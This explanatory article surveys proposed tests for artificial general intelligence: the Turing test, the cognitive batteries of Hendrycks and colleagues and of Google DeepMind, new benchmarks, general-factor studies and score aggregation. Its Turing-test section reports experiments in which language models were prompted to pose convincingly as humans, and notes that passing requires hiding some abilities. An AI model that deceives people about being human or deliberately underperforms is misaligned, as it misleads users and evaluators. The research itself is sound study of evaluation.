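# Proposed tests for artificial general intelligence: cognitive test batteries, economically valuable work and causal common sense

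## What would a test for AGI have to show, and why is there no agreed one?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly the breadth and level of human cognitive ability. Researchers and companies have proposed many ways to decide whether a system qualifies, from IQ-style test batteries to paid freelance work, but none is generally accepted.

Without an agreed test, experts disagree about whether strong new systems qualify as AGI. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, analysts at the research firm Forrester classed it as an early form of AGI, while the AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, held that the published evidence did not yet support the claim, as Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reported. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived but did not define it, according to Expansión's *La AGI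 ha llegado* (2026). Experts also disagree about AI systems in general. In February 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a Nature commentary by Chen, Belkin and colleagues, concluded that by reasonable standards generally intelligent machines already exist. The psychologist Alison Gopnik said in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that general intelligence does not exist in machines or in people. Much of this dispute is about what conditions a system must meet to count as AGI, and better data on what the systems can do would not end it. The dispute also matters for law because government strategies have begun to mention AGI, and which systems they cover may depend on whose definition the drafters had in mind.

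### History of the term

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used in almost any operation that would otherwise need a human mind. He feared that advanced AI and self-replicating manufacturing would push rival states into a fast and unstable arms race.

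Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested the same term for a book title a few years after Gubrud's paper, without knowing of it. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a volume on broadly capable AI with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought that title too controversial and wrote to friends for a better one. He dates this to about 2002, while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, gives 2001.

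Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that the term "artificial general intelligence" caught on among researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess and wanted to return to the original goal of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI research at the time, took it as a put-down of other researchers in the field.

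Early definitions of AGI set different requirements. Gubrud's emphasizes usefulness. In their book, Goertzel and Pennachin required some self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve complex problems in many contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown to the system when it was built. A machine that did every existing job competently but could not learn to solve a new kind of problem would come close to meeting Gubrud's definition but would not meet Goertzel and Pennachin's.

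### From definition to test

Applying a definition of AGI requires a criterion, which is the condition a system must meet to count as AGI, and an operational test, which is a procedure with tasks, scoring and a pass mark for deciding whether the system meets it. Proposals often give a criterion without a complete test. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a scale of AGI levels from "emerging" to "superhuman", and rated ChatGPT "emerging" because it did as well as an unskilled person, or somewhat better, on a wide range of non-physical tasks. As Scientific American pointed out, they did not specify which tasks to use, how many tasks make a system general, or how to measure the human level. Two careful people could therefore use the scale to rate the same system differently.

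A criterion for AGI may be necessary, so that failing it rules a system out, or sufficient, so that passing it shows the system is an AGI. It may also be both or neither. Chess is the usual example of a hard task mistaken for a sufficient criterion. *What is AGI?*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recalls that the AI pioneer Allen Newell and his co-authors wrote in 1958 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor". They added that there might be a trick to chess, something as different from human thought as the wheel is from the leg. As late as 1976, the mathematician I. J. Good thought that a program of grandmaster strength would bring ultra-intelligent machines very close. Programs did overtake the best human players, but they could do little besides play chess. Grandmaster chess is not a necessary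 criterion either, since almost every human being would fail it.

McPherson (2021) concludes in *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence* that success at one set task cannot show an ability to adapt to unforeseen ones. Broader tests help, but even a well-made one supports the verdict "not AGI" more firmly than the verdict "AGI". Burnell and colleagues argue that a system which lags behind people in any one of ten cognitive faculties, such as memory or reasoning, clearly lacks human generality. They also say that a system in the 99th percentile on all ten would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample of people captures the full range of human ability.

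A test for AGI needs construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures. Mitchell gives the examples of the SAT and the bar exam, where a machine that matches a human candidate's score may not be able to do what that candidate can go on to do. Validity can fail through contamination, which occurs when a system's training data contains test items or close copies of them. A contaminated score may reflect recall rather than reasoning, so Burnell and colleagues ask for private, held-out items and an independent audit of the tasks and results.

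A score also needs to be compared with a human baseline, which is the scores of a defined group of people on the same tasks under the same conditions. Burnell and colleagues would use a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and would give them the same instructions, answer format and tools as the machine. Other choices are easy to defend. If the comparison group consists of specialists, a machine that looked better than most people may fall well below the human level with the same answers.

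Finally, testers have to decide whether to test a model or a system. A model is the trained network alone. A system is the model plus its harness, the software that gives it memory, tools and instructions during a test. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning from one move to the next. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explained that the model was the same in both runs. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test whole systems, since those are what people use. They admit this is awkward, and compare it to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Tools can also damage construct validity. If a system searches the web during a history quiz, the quiz measures its skill at searching instead of its memory.

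### The Turing test

The Turing test illustrates most of these difficulties, because a machine has now passed it and the question of general intelligence is still open. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, one human and one machine, who both try to seem human. The machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably pick out the person. Turing argued that people who cannot tell the two apart have no grounds for calling only one of them intelligent. According to Physics World's *The Turing Test 2.0*, he had considered narrower tests, such as mathematics problems and chess, but chose conversation because it could cover all of them.

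In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the three-party version of the game with 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants recruited through Prolific. The interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and an AI system side by side on a split screen for up to five minutes, then decided which was human. The researchers analysed 1,023 games. They were mainly interested in OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and included GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, for comparison.

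GPT-4.5 and LLaMa were each tested with two sets of instructions. The plain version told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave some background, such as recent news. The persona version also told it to play a shy 19-year-old who likes video games and internet culture, writes very short replies, uses some slang and does not pretend to know much about the world.

| System | Instructions | Taken for the human, all games | Undergraduates | Prolific participants |
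|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | plain | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 | plain | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | fixed rules | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | plain | 21% | 17% | 25% |

An interrogator guessing at random would choose the machine as the human half the time. In both groups, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with the persona significantly more often than that, and so more often than they chose the actual human. ELIZA's low score is an important control because a result near 50% could otherwise mean that the interrogators were not paying attention.

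Few people took this as proof of AGI, possibly because the games rarely tested intelligence. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested the witnesses' knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often cited linguistic style when explaining their verdicts. One of the more reliable signs of a real person was not knowing something that an AI would know, so a capable machine has to hide some of its abilities to pass. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness and does not directly measure intelligence. The lowest scores in the table support this, since GPT-4o did no better than a program about sixty years old. Some interrogators judged that program human because they thought an AI would never be so rude.

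GPT-4.5 also dropped from 73% to 36% without the persona, so its pass depended on a paragraph or so of instructions that people wrote and selected for the purpose. Jones and Bergen think this hardly matters, because developers could train the same behaviour into the model. They also reject the idea that the models won by simple tricks alone, since a machine in the three-party game has to seem more human than a real person. This is a fair defence of the result as evidence of imitation, but it does little to show breadth, because a typical game ran to eight messages in about four minutes, which is too short to sample the range of human ability.

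Cameron Jones, the study's first author, told Popular Science in *ChatGPT passed the Turing Test. Now what?* that a major criticism of the test is its behaviourism, the assumption that to be intelligent is to display intelligent behaviour. One might want further conditions for intelligence. Turing himself may have expected more of a machine that passed. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) says he had in mind "child machines", inspired by the human cortex, that people would raise and that would naturally learn to deceive an observer as they grew up.

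Failing the Turing test is also weak evidence about a system's intelligence. The Conversation's *AI is closer than ever to passing the Turing test for intelligence* notes that developers often design chatbots to announce that they are not human, which makes them fail immediately, however capable they are. Passing is therefore not necessary for general intelligence, and since 2025 it has been hard to argue that it is sufficient.

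Rapaport (2026) distinguishes people who think language models passed the Turing test and therefore show intelligence, people who think they passed without being intelligent, and people who deny that they passed. The last position is easier to hold because Turing left the details loose. He suggested five minutes but did not specify whether the interrogators should be experts or how much they should know about the witnesses. MIRI expected much stricter conditions for the $100,000 Loebner Prize, a long-running contest for conversational programs, with 30 minutes of free conversation and audio-visual input. Communications of the ACM's *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test* reported that speakers at a Royal Society meeting for the test's 75th anniversary wanted to retire it because people are too easily fooled. Chen and colleagues believe that AGI is here, but in Erika Johnson's account for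 the University of California, Turing-test conversation is the lowest of their three tiers of evidence, below expert performance and superhuman discovery.

### Other early proposals and the present families of test

In 2012, Goertzel and colleagues suggested a coffee test, in which a robot enters an ordinary American house and works out how to make coffee. In Goertzel's robot college student test, a robot would enrol at a university, take classes as human students do and earn a degree.

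Both proposals assume that an AGI would have a body. Software mastered calculation while robots still struggled with laundry and doorknobs. As this became clear, Mitchell told Scientific American, common definitions of AGI moved away from the physical world and came to mean what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. The tests now most central to the debate largely follow that change.

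Proposed tests for AGI fall into four families. Cognitive batteries score a system on individual abilities and compare each score with people's scores. Work tests, a forerunner of which was the "employment test" of the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, count finished pieces of work that a client or employer would accept. Tests of causal common sense count correct judgements about what an action would bring about, or about what would have happened otherwise. Tests of learning speed count the new skills a system acquires, with more credit for skills that took less practice and prior knowledge.

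## How does a broad battery of cognitive tests score a machine?

Psychologists have tested people's cognitive abilities for more than a century, and the two main proposals for a cognitive test of AGI borrow from their work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapted tests made for people and gave AI systems a score out of 100%. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues proposed a different list of abilities and a plan to compare AI systems with a large sample of people on each one. The two proposals treat memory, speed and the human level differently, so the same system could look strong on one scale and weak on the other.

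### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a model of human intelligence named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory sorts abilities into broad and narrow ones. The evidence for it comes mainly from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying variables that could explain why people's scores on many tests rise and fall together.

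Suppose that a few thousand people take tests of vocabulary, general knowledge, mental rotation of shapes and paper folding. People with large vocabularies usually know a lot of facts too, so those two tests might correlate at 0.7, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Mental rotation and paper folding might also correlate at 0.7, while a verbal test and a spatial test correlate at only 0.3. A factor analyst would explain this pattern with two unobserved factors, a verbal one and a spatial one. In the model, a person's standardised score on each test is

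score = loading × factor + remainder

The loading is the strength of the link between the test and the factor, and the remainder covers luck and anything specific to that test. The correlation between two tests of the same factor should equal the product of their loadings, so loadings of about 0.84 reproduce the correlation of 0.7. The correlation of 0.3 between verbal and spatial tests implies that the verbal and spatial factors correlate at about 0.43 (0.3 divided by 0.7). An analyst with many more tests can run the same procedure on the factors and build a hierarchy.

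The CHC hierarchy has many narrow abilities at the bottom, such as induction (working out a rule from examples), associative memory and spatial scanning. Related narrow abilities form a broad ability, such as fluid reasoning or visual processing. General intelligence is above the broad abilities.

Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, and note that test makers revised almost all the major individually administered intelligence tests to follow it in the late 1990s and 2000s. Their co-author Kevin McGrew helped develop CHC, so their judgment is not neutral, though they do cite published criticism of the theory. The factors also describe how people differ, and the same abilities may not be correlated in machines.

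### The battery in *A Definition of AGI*

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its cognitive skills. The definition leaves out movement and touch because it is meant to measure a mind, not the quality of its sensors and motors. It also leaves out specialised professional know-how.

Hendrycks and colleagues divide cognition into ten abilities and give each 10% of the total score. They don't give fluid reasoning more weight, although it predicts people's performance on other cognitive tests, because they doubt that the same relation holds for AI systems. The table lists the abilities with the scores of two OpenAI models, in percentage points.

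| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | everything from recognising letters to writing essays | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | solving new problems without a learned routine | 0 | 7 |
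| Working memory | holding and changing information in active attention | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | keeping new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling knowledge quickly and without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | understanding and producing speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
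| Speed | doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The ten abilities closely follow the broad CHC abilities but do not match them one to one. General knowledge covers two CHC abilities, for example, and speed covers three. Each ability has narrower components with their own points. On-the-spot reasoning consists of induction (4 points), deduction (2), theory of mind (2), planning (1) and adaptation to a changing rule (1). Speed has ten components worth 1 point each, including reading speed, reaction time and how fast the system can move a mouse pointer.

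Many of the sample items look easy. One commonsense question is whether making a sandwich usually takes longer than baking a loaf of bread. In a theory-of-mind item, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The chips inside are mouldy, and the system must say whether she is likely to know that. A system that answers yes has confused its own knowledge with Mary's. Another question is about the key strategy behind Napoleon's victory in his South African campaign, and the right answer is that he never fought there.

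These items are only illustrations, because Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and leave testers to choose the questions. They argue that a fixed dataset rarely covers a whole ability, so a system can master the dataset without mastering the task. They name existing benchmarks for many components, but usually treat a good score on one as necessary, not sufficient, for earning the points. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time, which should keep the definition from going out of date. But two graders can give the same system different totals, as Hendrycks and colleagues accept, and a total means little unless the grader also publishes the questions.

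Manual grading offers some protection against contamination. Hendrycks and colleagues write that AI companies sometimes train on data very similar or identical to the tests, and advise graders to reword questions or write new ones of the same kind. For the induction component, they kept private two sets of Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which a test-taker works out the rule behind a pattern of shapes and picks the missing piece. The system takes both sets and earns points based on its average percentile in a human population. It gets no points below the 50th percentile, 1 point between the 50th and 90th, and 2 points at or above the 90th. It can earn these points twice, once with the puzzles described in words and once with them shown as images, for a maximum of 4.

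Other components have different standards. For chemistry, a system needs a 5, the top mark, on the Advanced Placement exam, which American high-school students take after a college-level course. Hendrycks and colleagues put that mark at roughly the 80th percentile of test-takers or better. To get full marks for science, a system has to meet this standard in only two of physics, chemistry and biology. For speed, it has to match the average well-educated adult. For adaptation, it has to make fewer than 15 errors on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the rule for sorting the cards changes without warning.

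Several components are scored all or nothing. A system earns the 2 points for visual reasoning only if it scores above 80% on each of five benchmarks, one of which is reading clock faces. A system that passed four of the five would get zero, the same as a system that could not see. A system could also improve for a year without any change in its total.

### How GPT-5 reached 57%

GPT-5's total is the sum of its ten scores: 9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 57. GPT-4's scores add up to 27. Of GPT-5's 30-point lead, 10 points came from seeing and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero because it could not process images or sound. On-the-spot reasoning added 7 points, mathematics 6, and reading and writing 4.

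GPT-5 often did well on one part of an ability and poorly on another. It earned all 4 points for transcribing speech, including speech in noisy recordings, but none for judging rhythm or music or for hearing the separate sounds within words. In working memory, it got full marks for text but only 1 point out of 4 for images and video. It earned 4 of the 6 points for producing ideas and words fluently from memory, but none of the 4 for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The standard for avoiding hallucinations is an error rate below 5% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without web search. Its 3 points for speed came from reading, writing and simple arithmetic. GPT-5 often took a long time to answer in its "thinking" mode, which counted against it.

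Its zero for long-term memory storage comes partly from the test procedure. The tester gives the system something to remember, such as a phone number, a 3,000-word story or a named, invented cipher. After the equivalent of 48 hours or a week of other experience, the tester opens a new session with external tools turned off and asks it to recall the number, explain the plot or encrypt a message with the cipher. The test gives 4 points for linking unrelated pieces of information, 3 for remembering the gist of stories and events, and 3 for exact recall.

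GPT-5 can do many of these things within one session because it can look back at its context window, the text and other input it can process at once. Hendrycks and colleagues count this as working memory. The model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, store what it learned in training, but ordinary use does not change them. A new session therefore starts without the phone number or the story, and the system has to learn about its user again. They compare this to amnesia.

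Developers often work around the gap by putting whole documents or codebases into a very long context window. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", because a strength in one ability masks a weakness in another. In their view, long contexts take a lot of computation and will not scale to tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. They also object that search tools can hide a model's unreliable recall of its own knowledge and its lack of a memory that updates. They suggest that a real solution might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience.

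In October 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% unlikely within a year. In August 2026 their project page for the definition still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% therefore describes a model from 2025 and should not be applied to the systems behind the AGI claims of 2026. A newer model's score also can't be guessed from its progress in mathematics, because GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing. Any higher total has to come from the other eight abilities.

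### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier AGI benchmarks, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, for leaving out parts of human cognition and for weak comparisons with human performance. DeepMind's 2023 levels of AGI did not include a set of tasks, and Burnell and colleagues' framework describes how to build one.

Their list of abilities comes from a wider range of research than CHC theory does. Besides tests, they draw on laboratory experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computational models. They arrive at eight basic faculties:

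- Perception, the processing of sensory information and text.
- Generation, the production of text, speech, movements or computer actions.
- Attention, the focusing of limited resources on what matters.
- Learning, the acquisition of new knowledge and skills.
- Memory, the storage and retrieval of information over time.
- Reasoning, the drawing of valid conclusions.
- Metacognition, a system's knowledge of its own thinking and its ability to monitor and control it.
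- Executive functions, which include planning, holding back an impulse and switching between ways of thinking.

Two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. The battery of Hendrycks and colleagues also tests parts of social cognition, but under other headings. For instance, it counts theory of mind as reasoning and recognising emotions in faces as vision. It has no component for metacognition.

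Burnell and colleagues divide each faculty into more specific abilities. Memory includes remembering to do something at the right moment, such as buying milk on reaching the shop. It also includes forgetting, since a system that never discards outdated information will store and retrieve information less efficiently. Burnell and colleagues score what a system accomplishes, regardless of how it does it. For example, language models receive text as chunks of characters, whereas people see, hear or touch it, but they require only that an AGI understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it.

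The evaluation has three stages. In the first, testers give the system a broad set of tasks, which should be private but open to an independent audit. Each task should isolate one ability as far as possible. The set should include tasks at the limits of human ability and tasks that are easy for people, because some of the easy ones are hard for AI systems. It should also mix formats, such as multiple choice and open answers, because the format can raise or lower a score for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

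Testers then collect the human baseline from a large sample. Burnell and colleagues want a broad sample that captures the range of human ability, but they exclude anyone without an upper secondary education because much of the knowledge needed in the real world develops in adulthood and through schooling.

In the third stage, testers find where the system's score falls in the distribution of human scores for each faculty. A system that outscored 640 people in a sample of 1,000 on the attention tasks would be at the 64th percentile for attention. The ten percentiles together make up its cognitive profile.

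To place anyone on a distribution, testers need a single score per faculty, and they can get it by averaging the tasks. Burnell and colleagues think a statistical model such as item response theory could be more reliable. Item response theory estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In its simplest form, the probability that a test-taker with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly is

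P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

The chance of a correct answer is 50% when the test-taker's ability equals the question's difficulty, and about 73% when ability is one unit higher. Unlike a plain average, this method allows a fair comparison between test-takers who answered questions of different difficulty.

Testers should also report how uncertain each percentile is. Badly written prompts can distort a result, and a task may fail to isolate the ability it targets. A generative AI system can also give very different answers when it repeats the same task.

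### Tests built since March 2026

Nobody could carry out this protocol in full when DeepMind published it, because many of the tests did not exist. Burnell and colleagues found useful benchmarks for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good benchmarks were fully public, so their questions could end up in a model's training data. The paper illustrates three cognitive profiles of hypothetical systems and reports no scores for real models.

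DeepMind opened a public competition to fill the gaps on Kaggle, a Google platform for data-science contests. In the announcement, Burnell and colleagues added executive functions to the list of poorly covered faculties and invited people to design tests for all five. The competition accepted entries from 17 March to 16 April 2026. It offered $200,000 in prizes, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries per faculty and four grand prizes of $25,000 each.

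Turn Bench, a set of simple turn-based games, was one winner in the executive functions track. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, describes how zxsimon and a partner built it. In the Farm Games, a player chooses each turn between gathering resources by hand and building a farm that will produce them later. The goal changes partway through, and the player may have to drop the original plan. In one game, Claude Haiku, an Anthropic model, spent five days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time, and it kept building after its output described this as a critical mistake.

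The Battle Games are a simplified version of Pokémon, with three creatures on each side and a hidden chart of which types beat which. The model Qwen3-30B found an ideal match-up on its third turn but retested its other creatures to confirm that they were worse. It settled on a plan around turn 13, just as the game reversed the chart, and did not explore again.

All five people who tested these games found them trivial. That is good evidence that the models failed at something easy, but the sample falls well short of the one in DeepMind's protocol and cannot show where a system stands among adults in general. A larger sample might not help much if nearly everyone won, because the game would then barely distinguish between players. zxsimon also admits that Turn Bench does not closely resemble real work and that its results are not stable across different prompts. A model's score may partly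 reflect how well the prompt drew out its abilities.

zxsimon had first considered a test of metacognition. Asking a model how confident it is produces a number, but the model may not act on it. A betting game could show the confidence that guides its choices. If a right answer wins $1, a wrong answer costs $3 and a refusal costs nothing, then answering has an expected value of p − 3(1 − p) dollars, where p is the probability of being right. This is positive only when p is above 75%, so a model that answers is implicitly at least that confident. The inference assumes that the model is rational, does not mind risk and wants to win as much money as possible.

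*AwarenessBench* (2026) tests metacognition through a model's account of its own reasoning. One task has 200 questions on whether the model can tell which conditions in a problem were relevant to its answer. A model that answers correctly but misidentifies those conditions shows a weakness in monitoring its own thinking.

In November 2026 DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, 2026), a benchmark of 544 prompts that measures how reliably language models answer simple, everyday questions. A model that answers such a question correctly once may fail on the next attempt, so the benchmark tests whether it answers correctly every time, as Rojas (2026) explained in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. DeepMind also offered $50,000 in prizes for new tasks that leading models still get wrong. By measuring consistency, the benchmark should help reduce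 one source of uncertainty in a cognitive profile, but it does not test any of the five neglected faculties.

### Where the two frameworks differ

| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference | a well-educated adult, represented by a standard for each task | a sample of adults with at least upper secondary education who take the same tasks |
| Aggregation | ten scores that add up to one total | ten percentiles with no overall total |
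| Speed | one of the ten abilities, worth 10% | a separate measurement across all abilities |
| Pass mark | 100% | none |

Hendrycks and colleagues report no human scores on their battery as a whole, and their standard for a well-educated adult varies from one component to the next. It requires average reaction times, a score in the top tenth on Raven's matrices and the ability to solve competition-level algebra problems. They concede that a score of 100% represents mastery of all the tested areas, which is more than a college degree implies. Most graduates would probably score lower, but without human data nobody knows whether a typical graduate would score 60% or 90%. It is therefore hard to tell how far GPT-5's 57% is from the human level.

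DeepMind's protocol would supply that comparison, but scoring above the median in every faculty is harder than it sounds. Half of the sample is above the median in any one faculty, so if the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above it in all ten. Factor analysis shows that human abilities tend to go together, so the true share would be larger, but most people would still fall short in at least one faculty. A system that passed would be more evenly capable than most of the people it was compared with. The education requirement probably raises the standard a little further, since adults with less schooling tend to do worse on cognitive tests.

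Hendrycks and colleagues add up the scores to get a single figure that is easy to quote and track over time. They warn that this figure can hide a crippling weakness in one ability, and recommend publishing the full profile with it. Burnell and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the ten faculties separately, but that leaves no simple way to rank two systems with different strengths.

Burnell and colleagues do not count speed as a faculty, because it also depends on hardware and network connections. They agree that it is partly cognitive, since a good strategy saves time, and that it matters in practice, as when a self-driving car has to notice a hazard quickly. Counting speed makes little difference to GPT-5, which would have 54 points out of 90, or 60%, without that component. It could matter much more for a system that reasons well but slowly. Such a system would lose up to 10 points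 on speed and some of the points for fluency, because fluency tests often have a 60-second limit.

The largest practical disagreement may be over memory. Burnell and colleagues think the division between short-term and long-term memory is a feature of human brains that may not apply to AI. They would measure how well a system, including its built-in tools, keeps track of information over time. If a chatbot saved notes about its user and consulted them in later sessions, DeepMind's testers could credit it with remembering, provided that the people in the comparison group could take notes too. Hendrycks and colleagues disable external tools in their memory tests and don't accept retrieval from a database as a substitute for integrated memory, so the same chatbot might still score zero.

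Only Hendrycks and colleagues state a score at which a system becomes an AGI. Burnell and colleagues treat a faculty below the human median as a significant weakness, but set no threshold for AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation. Burnell and colleagues want separate tests of complete tasks before anyone deploys a system, because researchers have not yet established how much a weakness in each faculty matters at work.

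## Do tests made for people measure the same abilities in machines?

Psychologists can learn a lot from a short test because human abilities tend to go together. In a digit-span test, a person hears a string of random digits and repeats them in order. In an n-back test, a person watches a stream of letters and responds whenever the current letter matches the one n steps earlier. Neither skill matters much in itself, but people who do well on such tests also tend to reason and read well. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) cites an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50 between human cognitive tests.

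A language model can repeat hundreds of digits because they stay in its context window while it answers. This shows that it can copy text, but not that it reasons like a person with an enormous digit span. The link between memory and reasoning comes from data on people, so researchers have to establish it again with data on machines.

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) adds that human tests assume basic abilities that nearly all adults share. An examiner does not need to check whether a job candidate knows that a cup still exists after it disappears behind a box. Human tests are also short and prone to contamination. A model may pass a theory-of-mind test because the story resembles others in its training data. Prunty and colleagues think experts could build tests valid for both people and machines, but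 only slowly and with great care.

Hendrycks and colleagues' battery avoids part of this problem by testing each narrow ability directly, so nobody has to infer a system's memory from its reasoning. But it still relies on sample tasks. For example, a system earns its point for adaptation by sorting cards under a changing rule. Card sorting is a useful sign of adaptability in people, but it is not yet known whether the same is true in machines.

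### Do machine abilities go together?

Ilić and Gignac looked for the human pattern in language models. The version of their study published in 2024 began with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and test results. Many of the models were near copies of one another, so the researchers cut the sample to 591. They chose 12 tests to represent four abilities from CHC theory: fluid reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects.

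All the tests correlated positively, a pattern psychologists call a positive manifold. A single general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance in the models' scores, compared with 40–50% in people. Models with more parameters scored higher, though the gains shrank as models grew. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning expertise acquired in training.

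Their result is not direct evidence about whether any model is at the human level. Gignac had proposed using "artificial general intelligence" to mean the positive manifold, the pattern of positive correlations among scores on different tests, because general intelligence in people appears at every level of ability. By that definition, a group of weak models could display AGI as clearly as a group of strong ones.

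Newer studies also find a large general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks. The paper treats this partly as a defect of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. If so, high scores on all ten amount to far fewer than ten independent pieces of evidence.

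Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, examined how the pattern changed over time. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the possible scores were missing. Only 19 models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. He used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation in them, and this single component captured 90%.

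Some of that figure reflects progress, because newer models are better at almost everything. Krakauer therefore fitted a straight-line trend to each benchmark and analysed how far each model was above or below the score expected for its release date. The main component still captured 77%. A model that beat its expected score in one subject usually did so in the others too.

Krakauer argues that a single factor no longer explains models' scores as well as it did. On four benchmarks, the main component accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% after September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering began to appear. The later figure is based on four models, which Krakauer accepts is too few to confirm a second factor.

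He also subtracted the main component from the scores and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Most of this follows from the method, though he takes it as a sign of hidden specialisation. The five benchmarks have almost equal weight in the component, so each model's five remaining scores must add up to nearly zero. Five equally variable quantities that add up to zero always have an average correlation of −0.25. His trend-adjusted scores are better evidence of specialisation. In those, school arithmetic correlated at 0.90 with programming but only 0.47 with graduate-level science.

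The cause of the general factor is also unclear. Krakauer points out that models share an architecture and much of their training text, and that companies tune them to well-known benchmarks. Any of these could make scores rise together. Models are also not independent subjects, since developers build each one to improve on its predecessors.

A general factor also cannot reveal a weakness that every model shares. If all models score zero on a test, their scores do not vary, so the test cannot correlate with any other. GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, both scored zero for long-term memory storage. The studies of the general factor relied on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, so testers can use the results to guess how well a model programs from how well it does arithmetic, but they still have to measure its memory separately.

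### How to combine ten scores

GPT-5's total of 57% is an arithmetic mean, which lets a strength in one ability make up for a weakness in another. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, so its geometric mean is zero however high its other scores are.

This seems too harsh. If GPT-5 had scored 1% of the maximum for memory storage, its geometric mean would have been about 39%, so a tiny improvement in one ability would have made it look much closer to AGI.

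Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise. He uses the family of power means, where s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores as percentages of the maximum for each ability:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

M(p) is the arithmetic mean when p = 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and is the harmonic mean when p = −1. Low scores reduce the harmonic mean even more than the geometric mean. Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24% and GPT-4 a score of 7%.

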